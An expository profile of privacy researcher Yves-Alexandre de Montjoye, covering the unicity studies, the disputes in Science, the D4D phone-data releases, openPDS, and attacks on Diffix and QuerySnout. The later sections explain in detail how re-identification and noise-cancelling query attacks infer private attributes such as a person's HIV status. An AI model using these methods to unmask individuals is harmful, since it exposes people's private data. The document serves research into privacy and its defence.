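# Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye: a career in privacy research, from MIT to Imperial College London

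## Engineering training and the MIT doctorate

Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye is an applied mathematician and computer scientist who studies how easily someone can identify individuals in data that no longer includes their names. He is a full professor at Imperial College London and directs the AI Security and Privacy Lab, according to the lab's *Team* page. The lab was called the Computational Privacy Group until 17 November 2025 (AI Security and Privacy Lab, 2025).

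He works with metadata, the records people produce as a by-product of using technology. When someone makes a phone call, the operator adds a line to a log. The standard format, given in *Data for Development* (Blondel, Esch and colleagues, 2012), includes the time, the caller, the person called, the length of the call and the antenna, but not what the two people said.

Suppose an operator wants to share a year of these logs with researchers. It deletes names and phone numbers and gives each customer a random code. Each customer's lines all keep the same code so that researchers can study how people move. The result is called simply anonymised data. Now suppose a man remembers that his colleague Anna phoned from the railway station just after eight on Monday and from the swimming pool on Thursday evening. He searches the file for codes that appear at both places at those times. If only one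 does, he has re-identified Anna and can use her code to find every other place she called from that year, including the hospital.

### Louvain, Paris, Leuven, Santa Fe

De Montjoye took four degrees in six years, none of them in privacy or computer security. Imperial College London's *Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye* profile lists a BSc in engineering and an MSc in applied mathematics from UCLouvain in Belgium, an MSc from École Centrale Paris and an MSc in mathematical engineering from KU Leuven.

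De Montjoye first used phone records to study societies. Before MIT, he was a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, where he wrote a paper with Nathan Eagle and Luís Bettencourt that was published at a conference at the end of August 2009. *Community Computing* compared rural and urban life using four years of phone data from all 1.4 million subscribers in a small country, and the three researchers found dramatic differences between the two. They inferred subscribers' region and social standing from communication logs and the denominations in which people bought prepaid credit. These denominations turned out to be a rough measure of wealth, and inferences of this kind later became half of the case he made in his doctorate.

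He also worked for the Boston Consulting Group and advised the Gates Foundation and the United Nations. His biographies don't date the consulting, but *Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, MIT Media Lab*, a profile from January 2015, mentions it, so it came before the end of his doctorate.

### Pentland's group and the privacy question

At MIT he joined Human Dynamics, Alex "Sandy" Pentland's group at the Media Lab. Pentland's MIT Media Lab page credits him and his students with pioneering wearable computing and computational social science, the study of societies through large records of what people do. Phone logs are well suited to that work. In *On the privacy conscientious use of mobile phone data*, de Montjoye, Gambs and colleagues note that researchers have compared the arrival of such datasets to the invention of the microscope.

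The comparison also shows why the group could not avoid the privacy question. Tracing how malaria travels with people requires long, detailed records of individual movement, and the same kind of record lets the man in the example find Anna. Pentland was already involved in privacy policy. According to the Media Lab, he co-led the discussion at the World Economic Forum in Davos that led to the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law.

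### The thesis

De Montjoye defended his thesis, *Computational privacy: towards privacy-conscientious uses of metadata*, on 29 July 2015. MIT Media Lab's *Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye Thesis Defense* (2015) lists the committee as Pentland, Harvard political scientist Gary King and privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti. MIT's record for the thesis (De Montjoye, 2015) gives 2015 as the year of issue. Some biographies date the PhD to 2016, probably because the file entered the university's repository only in March 2016 and at least one library catalogue lists the thesis as a 2016 publication.

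De Montjoye builds the argument of his thesis in three steps, starting with the claim that anonymisation "does not scale". He measured unicity, the share of people whose record is the only one matching a given number of known points, and found that four points of place and time single out 95% of people in a phone dataset and 90% in a credit-card dataset. The usual remedy is to blur the data. Under k-anonymity, for instance, the publisher coarsens a table until each person shares the same identifying attributes with at least k−1 others. This loses little detail when the table has only three columns for age, sex and postcode, but the loss grows as the dataset gets richer. In a year of phone records, almost any entry can set a person apart, and de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues (2014), in *openPDS*, expected that generic methods of this sort would end up suppressing or flattening most of the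 data.

The second step concerns risk assessment, which means asking what harm data could do before collecting it, and so requires knowing what the data reveals. As a counterexample, de Montjoye used an experiment he had published in 2013 with Quoidbach, Robic and Pentland. It predicted personality traits up to 1.7 times better than random from how and when people called and texted, without using the content of their calls or messages. (If people are sorted into low, medium and high on a trait, a random guess is right a third of the time, and 1.7 times that is about 57%.) An assessment would therefore have to cover everything anyone might infer from the data, now or later, with methods that may not exist yet. He thought such assessments would become steadily harder and potentially irrelevant.

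The personality result has not held up well. Mønsted, Mollgaard and Mathiesen (2016), in *Phone-based Metric as a Predictor for Basic Personality Traits*, gave 730 people smartphones that recorded location, physical motion and face-to-face contacts as well as calls and texts. Of the Big Five, the broad traits on which psychologists commonly score people, they found mainly extraversion and, to some degree, neuroticism in the data. In the journal version, Mønsted, Mollgaard and Mathiesen (2018), with 636 people, they could predict only extraversion significantly better than a baseline, and they called the success earlier studies had reported on all five traits surprisingly high. This weakens the example more than the argument. De Montjoye needed only to show that phone records reveal some things nobody deliberately put into them, and the 2009 top-ups also show that. The assessor's job looks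 no easier if specialists disagree this much about what phone data reveals.

In the third step, he argued that metadata could do a great deal of good, especially in developing countries, and he did not call for an end to sharing it. He thought nobody was likely to find a "magic bullet", but that technical safeguards combined with law could still strike a reasonable balance. To support this argument, he offered two safeguards of his own, which work in quite different ways.

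### openPDS: sending the question to the data

The first safeguard avoids releasing the data at all. openPDS is a personal data store, a database that collects one person's location, call logs and other metadata. She controls it and keeps it on her own server or a rented one. Outsiders use it through a mechanism called SafeAnswers.

De Montjoye and colleagues illustrate openPDS with a music service that picks songs to suit what a listener is doing. Such an app ordinarily copies her location and activity to the company's servers and chooses the songs there. With openPDS, the company instead writes a small program, called a SafeAnswers module, and asks her to install it in her personal data store. Before she agrees, she sees the question the module will answer, some sample answers and the sensors it will use. Whenever the service needs a song, it sends a request to the store, where the module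 chooses one. The module runs in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can read only the data she approved. The store's front end checks the output and sends the company the song's title, while her coordinates stay in the store.

This "turns a hard anonymization problem into a more tractable security one", according to the paper. Only the name of a song leaves the store, so nobody has to work out how to blur thousands of location points until they no longer identify her. The store still has to be protected from intruders and misbehaving code, which is difficult, but engineers know a good deal about how to do it.

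The same design can answer questions about groups. If a shop wants to know how many users are nearby, each person's data store computes a yes or no, the data stores exchange cryptographically masked messages, and only the total is revealed. This is the idea behind query-based systems, in which analysts query a dataset and receive aggregate answers, never the records. Most such systems keep everyone's data in one place, whereas openPDS leaves it with the individuals. De Montjoye later developed the idea further in OPAL, a platform for analysing location data.

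De Montjoye and his colleagues acknowledged the safeguard's weaknesses in the paper. Answers that are harmless individually can reveal something sensitive when a company combines them. A store that holds only one person's data cannot tell how unusual she is, so it cannot tell how vague an answer needs to be. A malicious app can ask too many questions or pool its answers with those of other apps, and even a refusal to answer may reveal something to an attacker. For each of these problems they suggested possible remedies from other fields, such as adding noise to the answers or watching for suspicious patterns of queries, but left them for later work. The safeguard was therefore still exposed to the inference problem from the second step of the thesis. De Montjoye's laboratory later published a series of attacks on query-based systems.

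The field evidence concerns whether people would accept the system, not whether it resists attack. In the first deployment, researchers used smartphones to follow people with diagnosed depression or post-traumatic stress, and a control group, for a month. Participants rated their comfort with the data collection at 4 out of 5 on average, and were significantly more comfortable sharing anonymous data than data tied to them. A second study, with Telecom Italia, Telefónica and the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, enrolled 70 young parents in and around Trento. Neither study could settle what the researchers called a chicken-and-egg problem, in which users wait for services that work with a data store while service providers wait for users who have one.

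### Data for Development: releasing a country's phone records

With the second safeguard, the data does leave the company's premises. In 2012 the French telecoms company Orange, with UCLouvain and MIT, launched the Data for Development (D4D) challenge, which invited researchers to work on phone records from Côte d'Ivoire. *Mobile Phone Metadata for Development* (2018) describes it as the first time the international research community had access to an extensive database of this kind from an African country. Blondel et al. (2015), in *A survey of results on mobile phone datasets analysis*, point out that in poorer countries a census is often missing or several years old, so phone data can give planners even basic information they lack about where people live and how they commute.

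*D4D-Senegal* (2014), by de Montjoye, Smoreda and colleagues, describes how Orange prepared its second data release. De Montjoye is the first author. He did not work on the paper about the first release, the Ivorian data, which a team from Louvain and Orange Labs wrote. As in the example of Anna, someone who knows a few of the places a person has been can find her in such data and then follow her for as long as the data runs. Both teams faced this problem, so neither released precise locations covering a long period.

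| | Côte d'Ivoire | Senegal |
|---|---|---|
| Source records | about 5 million customers, 150 days | more than 9 million customers, all of 2013 |
| Traffic between antennas | hourly totals | hourly totals, 1,666 sites |
| Precise places, two weeks at a time | 50,000 people per period | about 300,000 people per period |
| Coarse places, whole period | 500,000 people, 255 sub-prefectures | 146,352 people, 123 arrondissements |
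| Who contacts whom | networks around 5,000 people | not included |

For the Senegal data, the local operator, Sonatel, replaced customers' identities with codes before Orange Labs received anything. Orange Labs then dropped people who used their phones on too few days and numbers with more than 1,000 calls and texts a week, which it assumed were machines or shared phones. It moved each antenna site to a random spot within the area nearest to that antenna and reduced the timestamps to ten-minute precision. For the precise file, it drew a fresh sample every two weeks and issued new codes, so nobody could use a code to follow a person from one period to the next. Participants also received ready-made indicators of behaviour, such as how varied a person's contacts were, and the team applied k-anonymity with k = 3 to the columns most likely to identify someone.

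None of this makes the data strictly anonymous. De Montjoye and colleagues repeated in the same paper that four points are enough to find a user and that coarsening makes the search only slightly harder. The design limits what a successful search reveals to two weeks of someone's movements, or a year of them at the level of a district. In the Ivorian challenge, teams also had to sign non-disclosure and ethics agreements, which covered part of the remaining risk. This put the thesis's mix of technique and law into practice, and it succeeded in getting the data used. The first challenge drew 260 applications and more than 80 papers, on subjects from bus routes to the containment of epidemics.

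Before the Ivorian release, the organisers asked two computer scientists, Kumar Sharad and George Danezis, to test the anonymisation of the file recording who contacts whom. The file consisted of separate small networks, each built around one customer. A person who appeared in two networks had a different code in each, so that nobody could join the networks into one. *An Automated Social Graph De-anonymization Technique* (Sharad and Danezis, 2014) describes how they defeated this protection. Their first attack represented each person by a sorted list of how many contacts each of that person's contacts had. The anonymisation left these lists unchanged, and matching long lists gave almost perfect results.

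After the preliminary analysis, the organisers cut the number of networks from 8,300 to 5,000, removed the links among friends of friends, and deleted the number, length and direction of calls, so the signature no longer worked. Sharad and Danezis then trained a machine-learning classifier on examples of the same person in two networks to learn which traces survived. They tested it on two public social networks, Epinions and Pokec, after applying the revised procedure to both. With the classifier set to wrongly match only one in a thousand pairs of different people, it still linked 53% of the easiest cases (people close to the centre of both networks) on Epinions and 16% on Pokec. Across all cases, it linked about 6% on each. They concluded that the changes did not guarantee anonymity and regarded their rates as a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

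Linking two codes does not reveal who either belongs to, and 6% is far from a complete failure, but the codes were meant to prevent linking and the organisers had already repaired the scheme once. In November 2014, some months after Sharad and Danezis had published, the slides in UN Data Revolution's *Data 4 Development (D4D)* (2014) still presented the Ivorian samples as strongly anonymised. Later authors have sometimes overstated the finding. Pintér's *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* (2024) cites it as showing that the challenge's data was inadequately anonymised, without limiting this to the contact networks. Sharad and Danezis did not attack the location files, the part of the Ivorian release that the Senegal team kept and enlarged.

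## The re-identification studies and the dispute over them

De Montjoye claimed in his thesis, and again about the Senegal data, that four points are enough to find someone. The claim comes from two studies in which he measured unicity, one of phone records, published in 2013, and one of credit-card records, published in 2015.

### Measuring unicity

To measure a dataset's unicity, a researcher takes one person's record, draws p points from it at random, and searches the whole dataset for records that contain all p points. The person's own record always matches. If no other record does, the person counts as unique. The researcher repeats this for many people, and the share who are unique is the dataset's unicity for p points, written ε_p.

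The 2015 paper gives an example with p = 2. An attacker knows that Scott went to a bakery on 23 September and to a restaurant on 24 September. The attacker searches a file of simply anonymised card payments for customers who paid at both places on those days. Only one did, so S has one member and Scott counts as unique. The attacker can then read the rest of his payments, as with Anna's calls.

Drawing the points at random makes the test harder for the attacker than it might be in practice. Most of a person's points cluster in a few places, so a random draw tends to pick less informative ones. An attacker who could choose which points to collect would need fewer.

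*Unique in the Crowd* (2013), which de Montjoye wrote with César Hidalgo, Michel Verleysen and Vincent Blondel, analysed 15 months of phone location records for 1.5 million people. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of them, the figure he quoted in his thesis.

He worked with Laura Radaelli, Vivek Singh and Pentland on the card study, which *Science* published in January 2015. A bank gave them three months of payments by 1.1 million customers in 10,000 shops in an unnamed wealthy country. The records showed only the day of each payment, yet unicity for four points still reached the 90% he quoted in his thesis. If the attacker also knew roughly what each purchase cost, unicity rose by 22% on average. Most of that gain must come when the attacker has fewer than four points, since four already single out nearly everyone. Women were easier to single out than men,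 at 93% against 89%, and people with high incomes were easier than people with low ones, at 93% against 88%. The groups differed most in how they divided their time among shops.

### Why coarser data is still identifying

In the phone study, de Montjoye and colleagues tested the obvious remedy of making places and times less precise, and found that uniqueness fell only as about the 1/10 power of resolution. At that rate, data ten times coarser has about 79% of the original uniqueness, and data a hundred times coarser has about 63%.

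In a more drastic test, the card study's researchers merged shops into clusters of 350, widened each date to a 15-day window and kept only approximate prices. Four points then singled out fewer than 15% of customers, but with ten points the figure was back above 80%.

Rough arithmetic explains the jump. Suppose a blurred point fits one customer in 25. Four such points would fit about one in 390,000, which in a file of 1.1 million leaves the target and about three others. Each further point divides the number of others by 25, so a fifth or sixth would usually leave only the target. Real shopping habits overlap, so the attacker needs more points than this, but each point still leaves only a fraction of the remaining candidates. Blurring therefore raises the number of facts an attacker must collect, but three months of card payments provide plenty.

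### The letter to *Science*

The card study got wide press coverage, much of it reporting that researchers had identified people from anonymous data. In *Assessing data intrusion threats*, a letter to the journal that April, Barth-Jones, El Emam and colleagues (2015) objected that nobody had linked any card record to a name. They also thought the study assumed an unrealistic attacker and overstated the risk.

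Their statistical objection was that the data covered only a sample of the country's shoppers. If 5.5 million adults in the country shopped by card, as El Emam (2015) supposed in *Is it safe to anonymize data?*, the bank's customers would be one in five of them, and a customer who was unique in the file might match a customer of another bank. An attacker who found one match could not be sure it was the right person. El Emam added that a bank would hardly publish such a file openly, but would share it under contracts and security controls, which lower the risk considerably and which the study ignored.

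Luk Arbuckle, a data scientist, criticized the Scott example in INFORMS's *Let's be reasonable about data privacy* (2015). He argued that an attacker, perhaps three months later, would have to know that Scott paid by card at both places and on which days. Arbuckle wrote that he could barely remember his own purchases from the previous week.

El Emam declared a financial interest in Privacy Analytics, a company that develops anonymisation software, and Arbuckle had been its director of analytics. But El Emam wrote that data with only the names removed should count as personal information, and Arbuckle agreed that it was not safe to release. They disagreed with de Montjoye about whether better anonymisation could make it safe.

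De Montjoye and Pentland answered the letter by Barth-Jones and colleagues in the same issue, in *Assessing data intrusion threats—Response* (2015). They gave the example of a bank that shares its file with a retailer for analysis. The retailer already has named purchase records from its loyalty scheme and can match them to the bank's file. Other attackers could use receipts, check-ins on Facebook or Foursquare, or the locations that phone apps collect. If the target sometimes pays cash, the attacker needs a few more data points. An attacker may well know which bank the target uses.

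That last point weakens the sampling objection most. If the attacker knows that Scott is in the file, a double at another bank makes no difference, because only people in the file can match. The objection has force only when the attacker doesn't know this. Both sides gave plausible accounts of what an attacker might know, but neither measured how often anyone actually knows four such facts about someone else. De Montjoye and Pentland also left the argument about contracts largely unanswered, although the organisers of the Ivorian phone-data challenge had relied partly on signed agreements to protect the data.

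They concluded that "estimated probabilities of reidentification are not a useful basis for policy". This is hard to reconcile with the card study, which had called for a more quantitative assessment of that likelihood, advice that El Emam had praised. It is also hard to reconcile with de Montjoye's later work, since he spent part of the following decade building better estimates.

In another letter on the page, *A new privacy debate*, Meyer and Gotz (2015) accepted his finding and agreed that anonymisation fails to protect people, adding that it also distorts the data medical researchers need. But they drew a different lesson, that researchers should keep using identifiable records, with safeguards against misuse and more openness towards patients.

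### k-anonymity and the hospital records

In March 2016 *Science* published a second criticism, by David Sánchez, Sergio Martínez and Josep Domingo-Ferrer of Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona. In the version they posted online, *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2018), they repeated the sampling objection and called unicity a new word for "plain old uniqueness", which statisticians had studied for decades. They objected mainly that de Montjoye had tested a poor method of anonymisation and then blamed anonymisation in general.

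He had fixed the ranges in advance and blurred each column separately. A fixed range of prices may contain only one purchase, and a combination of broad ranges may still fit only one customer. Under k-anonymity, the publisher bases the ranges on the records. She decides which columns an attacker might know, sorts people into groups of at least k with similar values in those columns, and replaces each of those values with a range that covers the group. An attacker who finds the right group then has at most a one-in-k chance of picking the right record.

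*Supplementary Materials for How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization* (2016) gives a small example with k = 3. Three men treated at the same Los Angeles hospital are all listed as non-Hispanic, white or black, from Fresno or Kern County, and in hospital for 13 to 47 days. A neighbour who knows that John Doe is one of them cannot tell which entry is Doe's, but does learn that his treatment cost more than $250,000, because all three bills did. Everyone in the table's other group of three has cancer, so knowing that someone is in that group reveals the illness without identifying the person's record. The three critics acknowledged this weakness and addressed it with t-closeness, a stricter rule that requires the sensitive values in each group to be distributed much as they are in the whole dataset.

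De Montjoye's team could not share the raw card data, for contractual and privacy reasons, but offered a file showing which customers were unique at each level of detail. Sánchez and colleagues therefore ran their test on nearly four million discharge records from Californian hospitals in 2009. The state had already masked some values, which they replaced with plausible synthetic ones. The file covered every patient, so the sampling objection did not apply. An attacker who knew all nine identifying columns could single out almost 75% of the records. Blurring the data with fixed ranges never eliminated unique records, and 51 remained even when every column was cut into two halves. With k = 2 no record was unique, and the data lost less detail than under the safest fixed ranges in their main comparison.

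De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, dismissed this as a "textbook" example. They wrote that the hospital file was nothing like modern high-dimensional data, which contains very many facts about each person, and that the method fails on such data.

The hospital test shows that de Montjoye's blurring was a weak version of anonymisation. But the file has nine identifying columns and one row per hospital stay, and it doesn't link stays by the same patient. Sánchez and colleagues thought it "very rash" to allow such links in a sensitive release, but those links are what researchers want from the card and phone data. For data that must stay linked, the critics pointed to the variant k^m-anonymity, in which every combination of up to m transactions has to appear at least k times, but they didn't test it. With the hundreds of places in a phone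 record, that condition is far harder to meet than k-anonymity on nine columns.

De Montjoye's own practice fits this distinction. In the Senegal release, his team used k-anonymity for the summary indicators but not for the location traces. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye later granted in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019) that k-anonymity would give everyone in a dataset some protection, though not always enough.

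### Testing the sampling objection

The 2019 paper addresses the sampling objection for tables of personal attributes. It describes a hypothetical health insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers, without names. John Doe has told people he has breast cancer, and his employer finds exactly one man in the file with that diagnosis and Doe's birth date and postcode. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the 99,000 customers it left out, or to anyone else in California.

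Rocher and colleagues worked out how likely that is. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen person has exactly Doe's combination of attributes. In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else shares it is (1 − p)^(n−1). Estimating p from a small sample is hard because most combinations never appear in it. Their model, a Gaussian copula, learns how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is correlated, then uses these to estimate how rare a whole combination is.

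They tested the model on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data, where they could check its answers. When it had seen only 1% of a population and was more than 95% confident that a person was unique, it was wrong about one time in fifteen. They also applied it to a famous case from 1997, when the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used the postcode, birth date and sex of William Weld, governor of Massachusetts, to find his medical record. The model put the chance that she had the right man at 77%, so the critics' doubt was reasonable in that case. The chance would have been 99.8% if the record had also included his number of children.

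The paper's best-known claim, stated in its abstract, is that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans correctly. The analysis behind it covers Massachusetts, where the model estimates that 99.98% of people would be unique. The figure assumes that an attacker knows all 15 attributes and doesn't measure how many attackers do. Within those limits, the result refutes the insurer's defence, because leaving most people out of a file doesn't protect anyone whose combination of attributes is rare enough.

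Phone and card records needed a separate answer because they contain long trails of points rather than a fixed set of columns. In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, El Emam had argued that uniqueness would fall sharply in a dataset the size of a country. By his method, four points would single out only about 1% of some 20 million people. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye tested this method on phone records from a million people in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021).

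El Emam's calculation assumes that everyone in the full population is either unique or has exactly one double. If 30% are unique and 70% have a double, then in a random sample of a fifth of the population, only one in five people with a double will have that double in the sample too, so 86% of the sample will look unique. The method runs this calculation in reverse. Farzanehfar and colleagues measured 86% uniqueness in a sample of 200,000 people with two known points, from which the method predicts 30% for the full population of one million. The measured figure was about 70%. They also proved that El Emam's method always gives the lowest population uniqueness the sample allows, so his estimate was the worst case for an attacker.

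With four points, the researchers could single out 98% of the million people in the dataset. They then simulated larger populations from the layout of the antennas and from how often, when and where people use their phones. In the simulation, four points singled out 93% of 60 million people. That figure may be slightly high. Unicity can only fall as a dataset grows, but the simulation gave about 99% for 20 million people, more than the researchers had measured for one million. When they varied their assumptions about behaviour, the lowest result for 20 million people was 43%.

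They also derived a lower bound that doesn't depend on the simulation. Each person added to a dataset makes fewer people lose their uniqueness than the one before, so the share of unique people falls more slowly as the dataset grows. A straight line that continues the slope measured near one million people therefore lies below the true share. For 60 million people, the line shows that at least 22% would be unique with four points and at least 87% with five. The proof assumes that people's movements are independent of one another, which is not quite true of families or colleagues. Even so, 22% is well above the 5% risk that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data had adopted as acceptable.

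This settles the sampling objection for hourly phone locations about as well as possible without a whole country's records. It doesn't settle it for every kind of data, and de Montjoye's later work shows why. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) looked for a general rule describing how identification gets harder as the number of people grows. They measured correctness, the share of people an attacker identifies correctly. If the facts an attacker knows about someone also fit three other people, the attacker has a one-in-four chance of picking the right person, and correctness is the average of these chances over everyone.

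Their formula has two parameters: how much the attacker's information narrows the search on average, and how much the groups of people who look alike in the data vary in size. A researcher fits both to results from small tests, then uses the formula to predict accuracy in larger groups. If a technique identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, the formula predicts about 21% for 10,000. On 476 curves, covering demographics, phone records, shopping baskets, faces and writing style among others, its predictions for groups ten times larger were typically off by about five percentage points. The mathematics covers only cases where the attacker has the same fixed set of facts about everyone. For random points from a trail, as in the unicity studies, Rocher and colleagues rely on how well the formula fits the data.

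The fall from 99% to 21% illustrates the critics' 2015 warning that a technique can work well in a small test and be nearly useless in a city. According to Rocher and colleagues, research has shown that people can be identified in large populations from location trails and images, but has not shown the same for writing style or the apps on a phone. For purchases, the evidence tends to support de Montjoye. *Expanding the attack surface*, a 2022 paper on matching people by their habits, reports that accuracy fell only slowly as a grocery-shopping dataset grew, though nobody has rerun the 2015 test on all the card payments in a country.

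### The 2024 review

De Montjoye set out his current position in a review of the field with four co-authors. *Anonymization* (Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues, 2024) argues that traditional de-identification, in which the publisher removes or blurs details in individual records before releasing them, has strong limitations in the age of big data. The review turns instead to ways of sharing aggregate information: query-based systems, synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the statistics of the real ones) and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result.

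The review is less combative than the replies in *Science*. In 2016 de Montjoye and Pentland wanted policymakers to stop relying on de-identification and saw little merit in the alternatives their critics proposed. Gadotti and colleagues accept that no method is perfect, including the ones they prefer. They recommend using the modern techniques while also attacking them to check whether their guarantees hold.

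## From Harvard to Imperial: the laboratory and its turn to AI models

After his doctorate, de Montjoye became a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science. According to a biography by PETRAS, a British research network on connected devices, he worked there with Gary King, who had sat on his thesis committee, and Latanya Sweeney, who had found Governor Weld's medical record in 1997. At the same time, he held a post at the MIT Media Lab with Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist who studies how AI affects society. In 2016 he moved to Imperial College London as a lecturer, roughly an assistant professor, in the Data Science Institute and the Department of Computing.

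His biographies give only rough dates for his promotions. He was still a lecturer after advising the European Commission in 2018–2019, and had become an associate professor by the time of his second advisory post there. He is now a full professor. An older profile on the lab's website still lists him as an associate professor, but it also lists the second advisory post as current, while the AI Security and Privacy Lab's team page describes that post as past.

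### The Computational Privacy Group

At Imperial he founded the Computational Privacy Group. Like him, many of its members came from mathematics or engineering, according to the AI Security and Privacy Lab's *Alumni* page. Luc Rocher, who has a PhD in applied mathematics from UCLouvain, built the 2019 re-identification model with de Montjoye and Julien Hendrickx of UCLouvain, a collaborator since at least 2017. Ali Farzanehfar, a particle physicist by training, led the work on country-sized location datasets. Andrea Gadotti, who had studied mathematical logic, and Florimond Houssiau, an applied mathematician, worked with Rocher on the attack that first made the group known for breaking commercial systems.

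Ana-Maria Creţu then automated the search for such attacks. She left for a postdoc at EPFL in Switzerland in November 2023, according to her *News archive*. Shubham Jain studied systems that scan images on people's devices and later worked on language models with Matthieu Meeus, a mechanical engineer who had spent two years at McKinsey. According to the AI Security and Privacy Lab's *Igor Shilov* page, Shilov joined in October 2023 after leading the development of Opacus at Meta AI. Opacus is a software library for training models with differential privacy.

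The group tests a protection by trying to break it. Some protections have no mathematical proof, so the main evidence that they work is that attacks on them fail. Differential privacy has a proof, but a company can implement it wrongly or choose settings too weak to protect much. Google, for instance, released aggregate data on 300 million Google Maps users and stated a privacy guarantee for it. According to the AI Security and Privacy Lab, Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye showed that the guarantee was incorrect. It covered single events, but a guarantee for users has to cover everything one person contributes. The group also examined Apple's version of differential privacy, in which the phone scrambles data before sending it. Someone who obtained enough of one user's scrambled data could still infer which kinds of item that person preferred.

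### Diffix and its noise

The group's most detailed attack on a commercial product targeted Diffix, a query-based system from the German startup Aircloak and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. Aircloak promised analysts unlimited questions, a rich query language and little noise in the answers, and it maintained that the output fell outside the GDPR. It reported working with Telefónica, DZ Bank and Cisco. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) showed that the noise itself revealed private information about people in the data. The group presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2019.

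Diffix withholds any count below a threshold that varies around four. For each condition in the query, such as "age = 37", it adds two random numbers, each with a variance of 1, to every other count. One, the static noise, depends only on how the analyst wrote the condition. The other, the dynamic noise, also depends on which people the query selects. Both are "sticky", meaning that the same query always gets the same noise, so an analyst can't average it away by repeating the query.

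Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old in the dataset who lives in ZIP code 48828, and she wants to know whether he has HIV. If she asks how many 37-year-olds in 48828 don't have HIV, the true answer is 0 or 1, so Diffix withholds it. Instead, she asks how many people in 48828 don't have HIV, and then how many people in 48828 don't have HIV and are not 37. The two groups differ only if Bob doesn't have HIV, because he is then counted in the first group but not the second.

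If Bob has HIV, he is in neither group. Both queries select the same people, so the noise for ZIP code and HIV status is identical and cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. Only the noise for the extra condition on age remains, with a variance of 2. If Bob doesn't have HIV, he is in only one group. The true counts now differ by one, which the noise could easily hide, but the dynamic noise no longer matches, so it doesn't cancel. When the attacker knows k attributes, the difference has a variance of 2k + 2, which is 6 in this example and 12 with five attributes. A large difference therefore suggests that Bob doesn't have HIV.

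One difference is weak evidence, so the attacker collects more by leaving out each attribute she knows in turn and by repeating the queries for people who do have HIV. She then works out which of the two possibilities makes all the results together more likely. With five known attributes, this differential attack was right 92.6% of the time on an artificial dataset that suited it, according to the paper's results (its abstract gives 89.4%). Random guessing would be right half the time. On four more realistic datasets, the attack was right only 64% to 69% of the time, largely because Diffix withheld many of the counts it needed.

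Gadotti and colleagues had sent their manuscript to Diffix's makers. A week after it appeared online, the makers acknowledged the attack in a blog post but called it impractical because the datasets they had examined rarely met its assumptions. This was a fair objection to the differential attack. Three months later, the researchers responded with the stronger cloning attack.

The cloning attack uses dummy conditions, which change the noise without changing which people a query selects. In a database of adults, "age is not 15" excludes nobody, but Diffix still adds noise for it. To find out whether Bob is in one of the two groups that a pair of queries selects, the attacker repeats the pair with different dummies and checks whether the difference between the two results changes. If Bob is in neither group, the dummy's noise is the same in both queries and cancels, so the difference stays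 the same. If he is in one of them, the difference varies.

On the same four datasets, which ranged from 690 credit-card applications to two million synthetic phone records, the cloning attack correctly inferred the secret attribute of 87% to 97% of the people tested. The attacker knew between 6 and 40 facts about each person. The attack worked equally well when the researchers replaced the secret attribute with random values, so it wasn't guessing from correlations. A version that used fewer queries could target 55% of people and was right about them 91.7% of the time. It needed at most 32 queries per person, so capping the number of queries would not have offered much protection.

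The researchers ran these tests on their own implementation of Diffix's counting mechanism, built from its published description, rather than on Aircloak's product. But the flaw was in Diffix's design, which its makers changed. Francis (2021), in *Specification of Diffix Dogwood*, calls the dummies "chaff conditions" and describes two defences. Diffix no longer adds dynamic noise for ranges, and an analyst may exclude a value only if it is among the 200 most common in its column and at least ten people share it.

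Defences of this kind made the system harder to use. In *Diffix Elm*, Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues (2022) admitted that Diffix "ultimately failed to achieve widespread use", which they put down to how hard it was to evaluate, deploy and use. Their new version, Elm, dropped almost all of the query language, including the conditions on which the known attacks depended. They also defended anonymisation in general, citing the lack of reports of malicious re-identification. That is weak evidence, since someone who secretly looks up Bob's HIV status has no reason to report it. But Gadotti and colleagues did not find anyone who had carried out such an attack either, and showed only what an attacker could do.

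### Automating the search for attacks

Experts can take months to develop an attack by hand, and Diffix kept changing. De Montjoye worked with Creţu, Cully and Houssiau (2022) on *QuerySnout*, the first program to find such attacks automatically. It treats an attack as a set of 100 queries and a rule for turning the answers into a guess about one person's secret.

QuerySnout starts with 100 random sets of queries. To score a set, it creates thousands of practice datasets in which a coin toss decides the target's secret. It runs the queries on a copy of the system, without needing a description of how the system adds noise, and trains a simple classifier to predict the secret from the answers. It keeps the sets whose classifiers predict best, alters some of their queries at random and repeats the process for up to 200 generations.

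QuerySnout was right 78% to 80% of the time against Diffix when the attacker knew five attributes of the target and had a similar dataset to practise on. The differential attack reached 73% to 77% on the same data. Against a simplified version of TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' system for census tables, QuerySnout reached about 85%, while the better of two published attacks ranged from 57% to 78%. When the attacker knew the entire dataset except the one secret, QuerySnout's accuracy rose to about 90% against Diffix and 98% against TableBuilder.

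Creţu and colleagues examined the queries and found that pairs like those in Bob's example accounted for at least 97% of the accuracy. The program had rediscovered a known weakness and exploited it better than people had. It could not have found the cloning attack, because it allowed only one condition per attribute and so could not write the dummies.

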